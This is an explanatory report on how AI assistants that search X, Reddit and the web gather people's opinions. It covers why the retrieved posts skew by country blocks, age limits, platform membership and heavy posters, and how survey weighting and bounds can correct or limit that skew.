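# Correcting demographic skew when language models retrieve opinions from social platforms

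## How assistants come to report what people think

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini can search the internet when answering questions, and people use them to find out what others think of a film, a law or a candidate. The assistant often reads posts on X (formerly Twitter), Reddit and similar sites, but the people who write those posts rarely resemble the public. They may be younger, more often men, more interested in politics, or angrier. Demographic skew is the part of this mismatch that involves traits such as age, sex, education and place of residence. Polling organisations have used statistical methods for decades to correct a similar problem, since the people who agree to answer surveys don't match the population either. Correcting an assistant's answer means applying those methods to a few dozen posts that a search engine selected.

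The posts reach the assistant through retrieval, in which a language model, the program that writes the assistant's replies, searches for outside text and reads it before answering. The model also draws on what it learned in training, which adjusts its internal numbers over a huge body of text. That text may well include years of public Reddit threads, but the model keeps no searchable copy of them, as *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* (2026) points out in an analysis of ChatGPT's sources. Nobody can trace an opinion learned this way to its author or find out how old that author was. Retrieved posts do have authors, dates and links, so people can count them and, with some effort, correct for who wrote them.

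### From the question to the answer

xAI's *X Search* is the clearest public account of how this works for a social platform. It documents a tool that lets Grok search X. xAI, which develops Grok, sells the tool to software developers. The version of October 10, 2026 opens with a sample prompt of the kind this report is about: what are people saying about a certain topic on X?

When a developer sends that prompt with the tool switched on, nothing searches for the user's words as typed. The model reads the request and writes its own queries, using any of four functions as often as it likes:

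- a keyword search, which accepts X's advanced search operators and sorts the results by "Top" or "Latest"
- a semantic search, which looks for posts with a similar meaning even if they use different words
- a user search, which finds accounts by name or description
- a thread fetch, which brings back one post together with its parent posts and replies.

The retrieved posts go into the text the model is working from. It may then search again, with queries based on what it has just read, before writing an answer with citations. According to the documentation, results vary because the model picks its own queries, so two people who ask the same thing may get summaries of different posts.

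A popular subject can have many thousands of matching posts. The model will read a few dozen, and the sort order determines which ones. "Latest" favours whoever is posting at that hour. The documentation gives no formula for "Top". The wording of the query matters too. If supporters and opponents call a policy by different names, a keyword search for one name will find mostly one side.

Two examples in xAI's documentation give an idea of how many posts a model fetches. In one, the model fetched 19 posts for a narrow request about what SpaceX had posted about its Starship rocket in September 2026. The request covered only SpaceX's own account and asked for no more than two rounds of searching. In the other, the model ran two searches and fetched 44 posts and three user profiles. Even 44 may overstate what the model read, because a post that both searches return counts twice, and every reply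 in a fetched thread counts as well. Neither figure is an average, and xAI does not present them as typical. Still, both are far below the thousand or so people interviewed in an ordinary opinion poll, and xAI's pricing gives customers a reason to fetch fewer posts. The company charges $5 per thousand posts fetched, on top of the cost of running the model, and advises customers to save money by giving the model less to fetch.

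Developers can restrict the search to as many as 20 accounts or exclude as many as 20, set start and end dates, and let the model look at images and videos. There is no parameter for age, sex, education or country. A developer who wants 44 posts from people who resemble the adult population of Canada cannot request them, and has to work out afterwards who wrote the posts.

### Three routes to other people's opinions

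X Search is X's own search tool, used by a model from the same company. It finds new posts quickly, but they all come from people with X accounts.

Reddit runs its own answer engine, Reddit Answers. The site consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, where members post, comment and vote on each other's contributions. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes how the engine takes a short question, retrieves posts and comments from across the site, and combines them into one answer under several headings. The answer quotes some comments directly, with a link to each, and a panel lists the source threads with their scores and numbers of comments. Readers can therefore check the sources more easily than with most assistants. But voting, ranking and moderation have shaped this material before the engine retrieves it, and the paper's audit found that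 the engine strongly favours comments that are already prominent.

The third route is general web search, which may or may not return forum posts. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a feature that finds current information and links to relevant sources, with no special provision for opinions. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that such systems split a complex request into smaller queries, run them, rank the results and summarise a selection. In the summer of 2025, the researchers put nearly 56,000 queries to six AI search engines, which cited an average of 4.3 web pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on the first page of an ordinary search. Readers of the AI answers therefore see fewer sources, which the engine has chosen for them.

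When a model searches for opinions online, it sometimes decides where to look before it has seen any results. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, August 2026) reports a case in which ChatGPT aimed a search at a single subreddit and accepted posts up to ten years old. Six of the answer's eight citations went to that subreddit. *ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name* (Fernandez, 2026) adds that 48 of the 71 results in that conversation were Reddit threads. Four days earlier, on the same account, ChatGPT fetched 221 pages to answer a question about customer-support software, including 84 from Reddit, but cited none of the Reddit pages. Two conversations from one person's account cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that citations can be a poor guide to what the model read, which makes it hard to reconstruct the sample from them.

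Opinions on web pages may also not come from people at all. The audit *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used a commercial detector of AI-written text to check 19,154 pages that AI search engines had cited. The detector classed about 16% of them as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so this figure is an estimate.

### How much assistants rely on social posts

The evidence for Grok depends heavily on the kind of question. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Of its 14,415 Grok conversations, dating from December 2024 to October 2025, 57% included sources. X was the most common source, with 40,624 references, followed by Wikipedia with 12,507. Most of the other leading sources were established news outlets. In the same collection, Perplexity, an assistant built around web search, cited Wikipedia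 most often (2,919 citations), followed by Reddit (1,642). People choose which conversations to share, so neither set of counts describes ordinary use exactly.

Grok's sources look more conventional in studies where researchers ask it their own questions. *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* (Columbia Journalism Review, February 2025) describes a test in which Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked an earlier version about the coming German election. The great majority of the sources it cited were official websites or mainstream news organisations. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, found something similar in a far larger study. They asked five models about all 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days before the US midterm elections of November 2026, and collected more than 15,750 answers. Grok used the New York Times more than any other news outlet. Most pairs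 of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources when given the same question on the same day. Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of Grok 3's answers cited no website, though the researchers used trending search terms and did not log in.

These results are compatible if Grok uses X for discussion of current events and news sites for facts about an election, but that is a guess. None of the studies looks separately at requests that ask what people think, which matter most here.

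The same gap affects the best comparison across companies. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through several systems in *Answer Bubbles* and sorted the cited sites by type. Social platforms and forums supplied 13.4% of the results in ordinary Google search, 8.5% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries that appear above the search results) and 0.1% of the citations from an OpenAI model with web search. The summaries also made less use of the social media pages they did cite. But the queries came from people looking for information, and many wanted facts that an encyclopedia could supply. A low share of forum posts is desirable for those queries.

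Huang and colleagues reached OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model through the interface for software developers, which can behave quite differently from the product ordinary users see. *AI Chatbots Cite Reddit 17-44% of the Time in Browsers* summarises a study in which Anthony Lee put 120 requests for product recommendations to several assistants. ChatGPT and Perplexity never cited Reddit through the developer interface, but in a browser the assistants cited it in 17% to 44% of their answers. So the 0.1% probably understates what a person using ChatGPT would have encountered.

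The share may be higher in Chinese. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface* (2026) attributes 16.4% of citations to social media and independent content creators, though this category is broader than forums.

Reddit's share of an assistant's citations can change within days. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks how AI products cite websites. Reddit accounted for 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers from July 18 to August 7, 2026, but only 0.52% from August 14 to 17, a fall of 86%. Its share fell much less in two Google products, by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. *The August Citation Shift* (2026), from a second tracking company, Brandlight, reported a similar fall in ChatGPT of 88.9% in the week to August 16.

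Both companies sell services to businesses that want AI products to mention them. The programmer Simon Willison cautions that Promptwatch's numbers cover only the prompts it tracks, but in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (2026) he considers such reports credible hints about changes that OpenAI does not announce. The two trackers agree, which makes a pure measurement error less likely, although Promptwatch has not ruled one out.

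It is less clear why Reddit's citations fell. On August 8 the proportion of ChatGPT's background queries that named a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8%. A query confined to a running magazine, for example, cannot return Reddit pages, so this change could well have reduced Reddit's citations. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* notes that the steepest drop came six days later. The same article describes a similar collapse in September 2025, which one analyst tentatively blamed on a change at Google that made it harder for outside companies to collect the deeper pages of search results.

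In October 2026, Reddit announced that it would become a mainly logged-in site, partly to stop programs from copying its content. Fischer (2026) reports in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* that people who follow a link from a search engine will still see the linked page. Reddit will also continue to license its content, as it has to Google and OpenAI. It has not decided how much else visitors without an account will be able to see.

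A fixed adjustment for "ChatGPT's bias" calculated in July 2026 would have been wrong by the end of August, because the answers no longer drew on the same people. Correcting the skew therefore has to start from the posts each answer draws on.

### Four questions in one prompt

An assistant also has to identify whose opinions a question is about. The sample prompts in xAI's documentation show how easily this can shift from X users to people in general. One asks what people are saying "on X". Another asks, "How did people react to the Starship launch?" That prompt names no platform, and "people" could mean anyone, but the only search tool enabled covers just X.

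A prompt like that can be read as any of four questions: what posters are saying, what the platform's users think, what the public thinks, or whether the claim under discussion is true. Suppose a city plans to close its main street to cars, and a resident asks an assistant what people are saying about it. The search returns 44 posts by 30 residents, of whom 18 oppose the closure and 12 support it. To get those counts, the assistant has to interpret each poster's stance, meaning whether they are for or against something, which can differ from the mood of their words. For example, "Wonderful, another year of roadworks" expresses opposition in cheerful words.

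If the resident wants to know what posters are saying, the assistant should report the 18, the 12 and the reasons they give. It should count each author only once and say how it searched. It should not adjust the numbers for age or sex, because the question is about what these people wrote and an adjusted figure would misreport that.

If the resident wants to know what the platform's users think, the 30 authors whose opinions the assistant has are only a sample, and it must use them to estimate the opinion of a larger group. Survey researchers call the group a question is about the target population. Here it is everyone in the city who uses the platform, including the many who read and never post.

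Say that half of the 30 authors are under 35, and that 12 of these 15 younger people oppose the closure, against 6 of the 15 older ones. Suppose further that only 40% of the platform's users in the city are under 35. The sample then has too many young people, and the remedy is to give each person a weight, a number that sets how much that person counts in the average. Each younger author gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 and each older author 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. Opposition falls from 60% to 56%:

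(12 × 0.8 + 6 × 1.2) ÷ 30 = 0.56

If the resident meant the public, the target population becomes all adults in the city, and the same 30 people need different weights. Suppose a quarter of the city's adults are under 35. The weights are now 0.5 and 1.5, and opposition comes out at 50%:

(12 × 0.5 + 6 × 1.5) ÷ 30 = 0.50

So the same posts support three different figures, 60%, 56% and 50%, depending on whose opinion the resident asked about. The 50% figure is the least reliable because it is also affected by coverage, the share of the target population that could appear on the platform. An adult with no account could not have been among the 30, and the calculation uses older people who post to represent older people who have never opened the site. Thirty people are also far too few for a precise estimate, with or without weights.

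When a question is about the public, an assistant may be able to avoid most of this by looking for an existing survey. In Miyazaki and Thompson's Senate study, Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers, while GPT and Gemini hardly ever did. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on the outcome of events, more often than any site that collects polls. Betting prices estimate who will win, not what voters think of the candidates.

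Finally, the resident may have read that the closure will slow down ambulances and want to know whether that is true. The assistant then needs evidence about the claim, such as emergency response times from streets that closed earlier or a traffic model of the plan. Weighting the posters by age would give a better estimate of how many residents believe the claim, but would not help determine whether it is true.

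Requests of this kind are common on X, where users can bring Grok into a public conversation by mentioning its account. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million such posts in the last week of August 2025. They used another AI model to classify 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025. About 51% involved a search for information, 21.7% fact-checking, and 12.8% requests for opinions or advice. Fact-checking was more common deep in threads, where people have often already taken sides, so a count of the visible posts there would mostly measure who had joined the argument.

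## Who cannot appear: blocked countries, age limits and platform membership

An assistant can use public information to work out much of who will be missing before it runs a search. Coverage depends on whether a country allows access to the platform, how old people must be to join, and how many eligible people have joined. It helps to write down the target population first, then note roughly how many people each barrier removes and whether their opinions are likely to differ from everyone else's.

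### Countries that block the platform

Six governments block X as of December 2026.

| Country | Population | Block on X |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 billion | since 2009 |
| Russia | 144 million | since February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine |
| Iran | 92 million | since 2009 |
| Myanmar | 55 million | since February 2021, after the military coup |
| North Korea | 27 million | since April 2016 |
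| Turkmenistan | 8 million | "often inaccessible" by 2018 |

The populations are rounded United Nations estimates and add up to about 1.7 billion people, a fifth of the world. An assistant that searches X to gauge world opinion misses that fifth, even before differences in language or interest in the subject narrow the sample further.

The list of blocked countries needs checking every time, because governments impose and lift blocks at short notice. Pakistan blocked X from February 2024 to May 2025, Nepal for less than a week in September 2025, and Venezuela from August 2024 until January 2026. TechRadar's *Azerbaijan blocks TikTok, Instagram, and X amid growing protests over hijab rules* appeared in October 2026, after schools there had begun turning away girls who wore hijabs. Meduza's *Schools in Azerbaijan are barring girls who wear hijabs from class* (2026) describes users losing TikTok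 and Instagram, the country's two most popular social networks, during the protests. Anyone searching those sites for Azerbaijani opinion on the hijab ban would have been doing so just as the people most affected by it lost access.

Each platform is blocked in a different set of countries. Indonesia, where X is open, blocked Reddit in 2014 over pornography. Albania banned TikTok for a year in 2025, and seven governments restricted the messaging app Telegram that year, according to figures from Surfshark, which sells privacy software, in TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns*. In Russia, the restrictions extend well beyond X. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that the authorities began restricting Telegram in February 2026, and that YouTube, WhatsApp and Facebook disappeared from the national register that turns site names into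 internet addresses.

Access can change greatly within a year, as it did in Iran in 2026. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, names Iran and Russia as the countries that sped up efforts to cut themselves off from the global internet. VPNLab.io's *Freedom on the Net 2026*, a news summary of Freedom House's annual report, describes a near-total shutdown of 20 days in January and a blackout of about 88 days that began in late February. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that users still found Instagram and TikTok extremely hard to reach in June. By September the authorities had restored access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. Posts from Iran in March and October 2026 therefore come from quite different groups of people, although X was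 officially blocked in both months.

A government can also leave the platform open and block particular accounts. İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association, counted 4,947 X accounts that Turkey blocked from September to November 2026. İFÖD's *Üç Ayda On Yılın Toplamı Aşıldı* (2026) reports that this is more than the authorities blocked in 2015–2025 under one of the two legal provisions they used, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the new count covers both. Bianet's *Turkey blocked access to nearly 5,000 X accounts in three months* (2026) lists journalists and LGBTI+ groups among the targets, along with accounts posting about a crisis in investment funds. The blocked accounts are a tiny share of Turkish users, but they were blocked for what they post, and some have large audiences. Samanyolu Haber's *Son iki ayda 2 bin 137 X hesabı engellendi* (2026) gives a combined 21.5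 million followers for 795 of the accounts blocked by the end of October, counting a person who follows several of them more than once. The blocks apply inside Turkey, so a search run from another country may still return the posts, but without the replies that readers in Turkey would have written.

### Brazil without X

On 30 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a judge of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, ordered internet providers to block X after the company refused to name a legal representative in the country. Press estimates put the number of Brazilians using X at about 20 million to 40 million, and nearly all of them lost ordinary access when the block began shortly after midnight. They regained it on 8 October, after X had paid about $5.2 million in fines and appointed a representative.

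People in Brazil could still post on X through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, but they risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. The right-wing congressman Marcel van Hattem announced on X that he was posting that way. Brazilians who accepted the ruling had good reason to stop posting there. Bluesky, a rival network, gained more than a million Brazilian users in two days.

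An assistant searching X that September for Brazilian opinion on the block would have found emigrants, foreigners and opponents willing to risk the fine, but very few people who thought the judge was right. Thousands of Brazilians protested against the block in São Paulo on 7 September, but the assistant could not have told from posts on X how many others agreed with them.

X's archive still has hardly any posts from Brazilians for the more than five weeks in 2024 when Brazil blocked the platform, except on 18 September, when X rerouted its traffic and briefly got round the block. An assistant asked how Brazilian opinion moved that year could chart posts for and against the government and show a sharp swing in those weeks, even if no Brazilian had changed their mind. It is safest to mark those dates as missing.

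### Why people who get round a block are unusual

People who post from a blocked country are a poor sample of its population, because posting takes money, some technical skill, a reason to bother and, in some places, courage. By 2020 Chinese courts had sent at least hundreds of people to prison for what they posted, shared or liked on Twitter. Meanwhile, state broadcasters, large companies and dozens of Chinese embassies and diplomats were posting there openly. A search for Chinese opinion on X is therefore likely to return a mixture of official accounts, emigrants and people angry enough to take the risk. This mixture could lean for or against the government, and it is impossible to tell which from the posts.

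VPNLab.io reports that by May 2026, providers in Iran were selling packages that restored access to the global internet, at five times the normal price, to customers who consented to surveillance. Those customers were presumably richer than most Iranians and more careful about what they wrote. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia had blocked 469 VPN services by February 2026, so Russians who want to read X have to keep finding new ones.

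The skew shrinks as getting round a block becomes common. Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice-president, complained in September 2026 that mass use of VPNs was weakening the state's own online security, Vesti.az reports. If half a country uses a VPN, using one is a weak sign of a person's politics. But VPN users' connections appear to come from somewhere else, which makes it harder to infer an account's country.

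### Age limits

In December 2025, Australia banned children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social platforms, including X and Reddit. Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, counted seven countries with such bans in force by mid-October 2026 and more than 60 formally exploring restrictions. The minimum age and the services covered differ by country. Turkey's rules took effect on 1 November. Samanyolu Haber reports that nobody under 15 may open an account and that existing users have until 31 March 2027 to verify their age.

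These bans hardly change coverage for most questions, since opinion polls normally target adults. They matter when the question is about young people, such as what teenagers think of the bans or whether schools should ban phones.

The law is a poor guide to who is on a platform. VPNLab.io reports that around 5 million accounts were deleted in Australia by March 2026, but Perrino cites government research and a study in the *British Medical Journal* that both found more than 80% of under-16s still using social media in the first months of the ban. Both can be right, because one child may have held several accounts or opened a new one. Only 7% of Australian children reported using a VPN to avoid the ban. Most had easier methods, and some fooled the age checks by drawing on a moustache. An assistant studying Australian posts should therefore not assume that the children have gone. Some now have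 accounts that give an adult's age, so they will be placed in the wrong age group.

Age checks may also drive away adults. Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would run the checks through the state's identity system, which VPNLab.io notes would tie every account to a real name. Adults who criticise the government might well give up their accounts instead. In Malaysia, Perrino reports, companies declined to check users against government identity documents, and the government postponed its ban to January 2027.

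### Where anyone can join, most people have not

In the United States no law keeps an adult off X or Reddit, but most adults use neither. The standard figures come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) found that 21% of adults ever used X and 26% ever used Reddit. In Pew's next survey, of 5,511 adults between January and June 2026, the figures were 18% for X and 25% for Reddit.

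| US adults, 2026 | Use X | Use Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 25% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 40% |
| Aged 30–49 | 20% | 35% |
| Aged 50–64 | 17% | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% | 6% |
| High school or less | 14% | 12% |
| Some college | 20% | 27% |
| College graduate | 22% | 36% |
| Republican or leaning Republican | 20% | 20% |
| Democratic or leaning Democratic | 19% | 32% |

Age makes the largest difference on both sites. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, but they make up about 34% of the adults who use X (0.20 × 31 ÷ 18). Using the same calculation, people aged 65 and over are nearly a quarter of adults but only about 9% of X's users. On Reddit, education matters almost as much as age. A college graduate is three times as likely to use the site as someone who stopped at high school.

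Party is less stable. In 2023, 26% of Democrats used X, compared with 20% of Republicans. Gottfried and Park report that by 2025 the figures were 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans, and in 2026 the two parties are within a point of each other. An assistant that assumes X users lean Democratic, or lean strongly Republican, is relying on old figures.

A platform with equal membership can still have an unequal audience for politics. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) covers only people who regularly get news on each site. Of these users, 56% on X are Republicans or lean Republican, while 63% on Reddit are Democrats or lean Democratic. Two-thirds on both sites are men. The people whose posts appear in a search about a news story probably resemble this group more than the membership as a whole.

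"Ever use" is also a loose measure of who could appear. Only 10% of adults told Pew in 2025 that they visited X daily, and members who visit vary greatly in how much they post.

### How much harm the missing people do

Let *m* be the share of the target population that is missing, *C* the average opinion of the people covered and *M* the average opinion of the people missing. The true average for the whole population is

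(1 − *m*) × *C* + *m* × *M*

Someone who sees only the covered people will report *C*. Subtracting the true average from *C* leaves the coverage bias:

bias = *m* × (*C* − *M*)

Suppose 20% of a population is missing. A proposal is supported by 60% of those covered and 30% of those missing. True support is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54%, so the reported figure of 60% is 6 points too high. The formula gives the same error, 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 6 points.

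The formula multiplies the missing share by the difference in opinion between the missing people and everyone else, so even a large missing share causes no error if the two groups think alike. Owners of left-handed scissors, for example, probably have much the same views whether or not they use X. When members and non-members disagree on a subject, such as pensions on a site with few pensioners, even a small missing share can cause substantial error.

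*M* is usually unknown, so the estimate should be calculated at both of its extremes. If none of the missing 20% support the proposal, true support is 0.8 × 60 = 48%. If all of them do, it is 48 + 20 = 68%. These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The gap between them always equals the missing share, here 20 points, and reading more posts does not narrow it. Both limits also depend on the 60% being exact, but a real estimate of what the covered people think has its own errors, which add to the uncertainty.

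The same calculation gives wide ranges for American adults. 82% of them are missing from X, so if 60% of its users support a policy, support among all adults could be anywhere from 11% to 93%. Reddit is missing 75%, so the same level of support among its users gives a range of 15% to 90%.

Americans who avoid X surely don't all hold the same opinion, so an analyst can narrow the range by assuming limits on how many of them support the proposal. In the example with 20% missing, assuming that between 20% and 70% of those people support it gives a range of 52% to 62%. This range is far more useful, but it is narrower only because of the assumption, which readers need to see to judge the result.

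### Why weights cannot fill an empty group

Weighting divides a group's share of the population by its share of the sample, so a group with nobody in the sample would require dividing by zero. Choosing a very large weight instead does not help, because there is nobody to apply it to.

In practice the gap is easy to miss, because analysts merge the empty group with its neighbour. The earlier example of a city closing its main street may have done this in arriving at 50% opposition among all adults. Suppose that all 15 of the older authors were between 35 and 64, and that a fifth of the city's adults are 65 or over. The under-35s are a quarter of adults with 80% opposed, and the 35–64 group is 55% of adults with 40% opposed. Together they contribute

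0.25 × 80 + 0.55 × 40 = 42 points

The other 8 points in the 50% came from assuming that retired people think like the middle-aged. If 70% of retired people oppose the closure, perhaps because they depend on being driven to the shops, total opposition is 56%. If we know nothing about their views, total opposition could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

When a search returns no one from a group, an assistant should also check why. A group that makes up 2% of a platform's users will be absent from more than half of all random samples of 30 users, and a further search may well find some. Searching X again for North Koreans would waste money, because almost all of them are blocked from using it.

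### What can stand in for the missing

One substitute is a platform that the missing people do use. Russians have VK, a social network, and MAX, a messenger that VK launched in 2025. Human Rights Watch reports that MAX had 77.5 million monthly users by February 2026, against 95.7 million for Telegram. The government has required phone makers to install MAX on new devices and has moved school communications onto it, so coverage is excellent. But people with close ties to the government own and control VK, and users worry about how much data MAX collects. Since September 2025, Russians can also be fined for deliberately searching for "extremist" material online. In the formula, a local platform makes *m* smaller but *C* less trustworthy, since people who are present may not write what they think. China's Weibo has the same problem, because censors delete posts. Such sites are good for learning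 what people complain about within the permitted limits, such as prices or a bad hospital, but they are close to useless for measuring support for the government.

A survey is usually better because it can reach people who never go online. For its 2025 survey of platform use, Pew mailed invitations to a random sample of home addresses and later sent paper forms to those who had not replied. Of the 5,022 people who took part, 2,331 answered on paper. Surveys miss people too, and this one had a response rate of only 29%, but nearly every adult had some chance of being selected, unlike in a search of X. Even a survey of one missing group helps. If a local poll of pensioners had found 70% against closing the main street, the assistant could have used that figure directly in the calculation above.

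Surveys can also mislead where people fear the state. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found support for the Communist Party above 90% when they asked directly. They also ran list experiments, in which half the respondents say how many of a few harmless statements they agree with, and the other half do the same for a list with a sensitive statement added. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has revealed an answer. Measured this way, support for the party fell to between 50% and 70%. A sample of posts corrected to match the direct figure would therefore still have a large error, because it would overstate support.

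The newest substitute is the simulated respondent. A researcher gives a language model a description, such as a 70-year-old widow in a small town, and asks it to answer as that person would. This method costs almost nothing and can be used for any group, including those pollsters can't reach.

The best results come from models that know a great deal about each person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model then predicted their answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But this method requires an interview with every person simulated, and a researcher who can interview the people missing from a platform can ask for their opinions directly instead of simulating them.

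Later tests were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui, Merlau and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real Americans from their earlier survey answers, then asked both the people and the copies new questions in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, their answers correlated at only about 0.2 on average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The copies' answers also varied less than the people's. The personal detail did little to improve estimates of the population average, which is the figure an assistant needs. The copies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and so less accurate for several of the groups that X and Reddit already lack.

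*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When asked to speak as a member of a group, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine the group would say. They also gave a narrower range of answers than real members did. The paper's explanation for the first result is that online text is seldom labelled with its author's identity but contains plenty of writing about other people's identities.

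These studies used older models, and newer ones may be more accurate. But even better models would have little to draw on when simulating people who are absent from the internet or afraid to speak, because a simulation can only use what people have already written or told a pollster. Because these groups are missing from the data, researchers also have no real answers to check the simulation against.

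A simulated answer can still serve as one guess at *M*, provided the assistant labels it as a guess and leaves simulated people out of the sample count. A bad guess does more harm when more people are missing. If the model is wrong about the missing people by 20 points, the estimate moves by 4 points when 20% are missing, but by more than 16 points for American adults and X, since 82% of them are not on the platform.

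## Who is heard most: heavy posters, votes and search ranking

Even among people who are free to post, some appear in search results more often than others. Someone who posts forty times a day creates forty posts that a search could find, while someone who only reads creates none. Other users' votes then move some posts up the page and leave the rest where few people look. The assistant picks a few dozen posts from its search results.

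### A few accounts write most of the posts

Measuring how unevenly people post requires a sample that includes people who never post. Pew Research Center built one by asking survey respondents for their Twitter account names and looking up what each account had posted. Its report *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covers 917 public accounts over three months in 2021. The most active 25% of accounts posted 97% of the tweets, counting replies and retweets. The median account in that group posted 65 times a month, and the median account among the rest posted nothing. An earlier Pew study, covered in Search Engine Journal's *10% of Twitter Users are Creating 80% of Tweets*, found that 10% of American users wrote 80% of American tweets.

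Even fewer people posted about politics. Pew Research Center found that in the year to June 2019, the median user never tweeted about national politics, and 69% did so at most once.

Twitter has since become X, its owner and many of its users have changed, and the newer figures come from less representative samples. *The Community Archive* (2026) describes a collection of X histories that users uploaded themselves, in which the top fifth of authors wrote 64% of the posts. Posting probably looks less concentrated there because people who never post are not in the collection.

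On Reddit, the same inequality appeared even in groups that researchers had set up for discussion. Y94's *Study finds a small minority dominates online political debates* (2025) reports on an experiment with 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities. Over four weeks and 20 political topics, 189 of them never posted, and a handful wrote most of the 5,819 comments. Offering people up to $40 barely increased participation. Members who stayed quiet found the discussions more toxic than active commenters did, but among those who posted, people who saw the discussion as toxic posted more. Petrova's *How online toxicity silences the majority and fuels power users* (2026) describes the same split.

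To see how heavy posters affect a count of opinions, suppose 100 accounts write 1,000 posts about a proposal, and 10 of the accounts write 800 of the posts. Among the heavy posters, 80% are in favour, compared with 40% of everyone else. Within each group, supporters and opponents post equally often.

| | Accounts | Accounts in favour | Posts | Posts in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy posters | 10 | 8 | 800 | 640 |
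| Everyone else | 90 | 36 | 200 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 44 | 1,000 | 720 |

The proposal has the support of 72% of the posts but only 44% of the people. The gap depends on how much the heavy posters over-contribute and on how far their opinions differ from everyone else's:

gap = (share of posts − share of accounts) × difference in opinion = (0.8 − 0.1) × (80 − 40) = 28 points

If heavy and light posters agreed, the gap would be zero no matter how unequally they posted. If an assistant drew 44 of these posts at random, about 35 would come from the ten heavy posters, so the sample would have at most about 19 authors.

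Heavy and light posters do differ on political subjects. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses two large election surveys that asked Americans how they had voted and how often they posted about politics. In 2024, Democratic voters slightly outnumbered Republican voters among X's users, but weighting users by how much they posted gave Republicans a modest majority. The same weighting for 2020 gave Democrats a lead of about 45 points. By 2024, Democrats were still visiting the site but posting much less.

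These figures are based on people's memories of their own habits, which Törnberg had to convert into numbers of posts. Törnberg counted people who posted several times a day as writing 20 posts a month. The real number must be higher, so the figures may well understate how far the heaviest posters dominate.

Törnberg also measured how much more warmly people felt towards one party than the other. The wider that gap, the more they posted about politics. A search for political opinion on X will therefore tend to miss people who feel similarly about both parties, even if it finds the right numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

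Heavy posters can also differ from other users in age. In Pew's 2021 study, 44% of users who averaged at least 20 tweets a month were under 30, compared with 20% of those who tweeted less. The heavy posters were also more likely to use Twitter to express their opinions (77% against 29%).

People who read social media tend to assume that a large number of posts comes from a large number of people. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, asked Americans about severely toxic comments on Reddit. Earlier research had found that 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one such comment in 18 months, and that these accounts wrote 33.3% of all content on the site. Participants guessed that these accounts wrote 38% of the content, which was close, but also that they made up 38% of accounts, about twelve times the true figure.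 An assistant makes the same error if it reports a share of posts as a share of people.

### Votes and early visibility

Posting a lot does not guarantee an audience. In a typical month, the heavy tweeters Pew studied each received an average of 37 likes and one retweet across all their posts.

Attention can be even more concentrated than posting. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) examined 15,767 posts by 8,148 users, an average of about two each. The top 1% of users, 81 accounts, received 61.5% of the engagement (likes, replies and reposts), and the top 10% received 96.2%. These figures cover one topic in one language, but if X's "Top" order relies on engagement, as its name suggests, a search on that topic would return posts mostly from a few hundred of these accounts.

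Reddit members vote posts and comments up or down, and the site uses the votes to decide what to show first. People mostly look at what is near the top. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked volunteers' browsing and found they were about four times as likely to interact with the first post in a list as with the tenth. Activity fell sharply after the 25th post, the last on the first page. Early upvotes therefore bring a post more readers, some of whom also vote for it.

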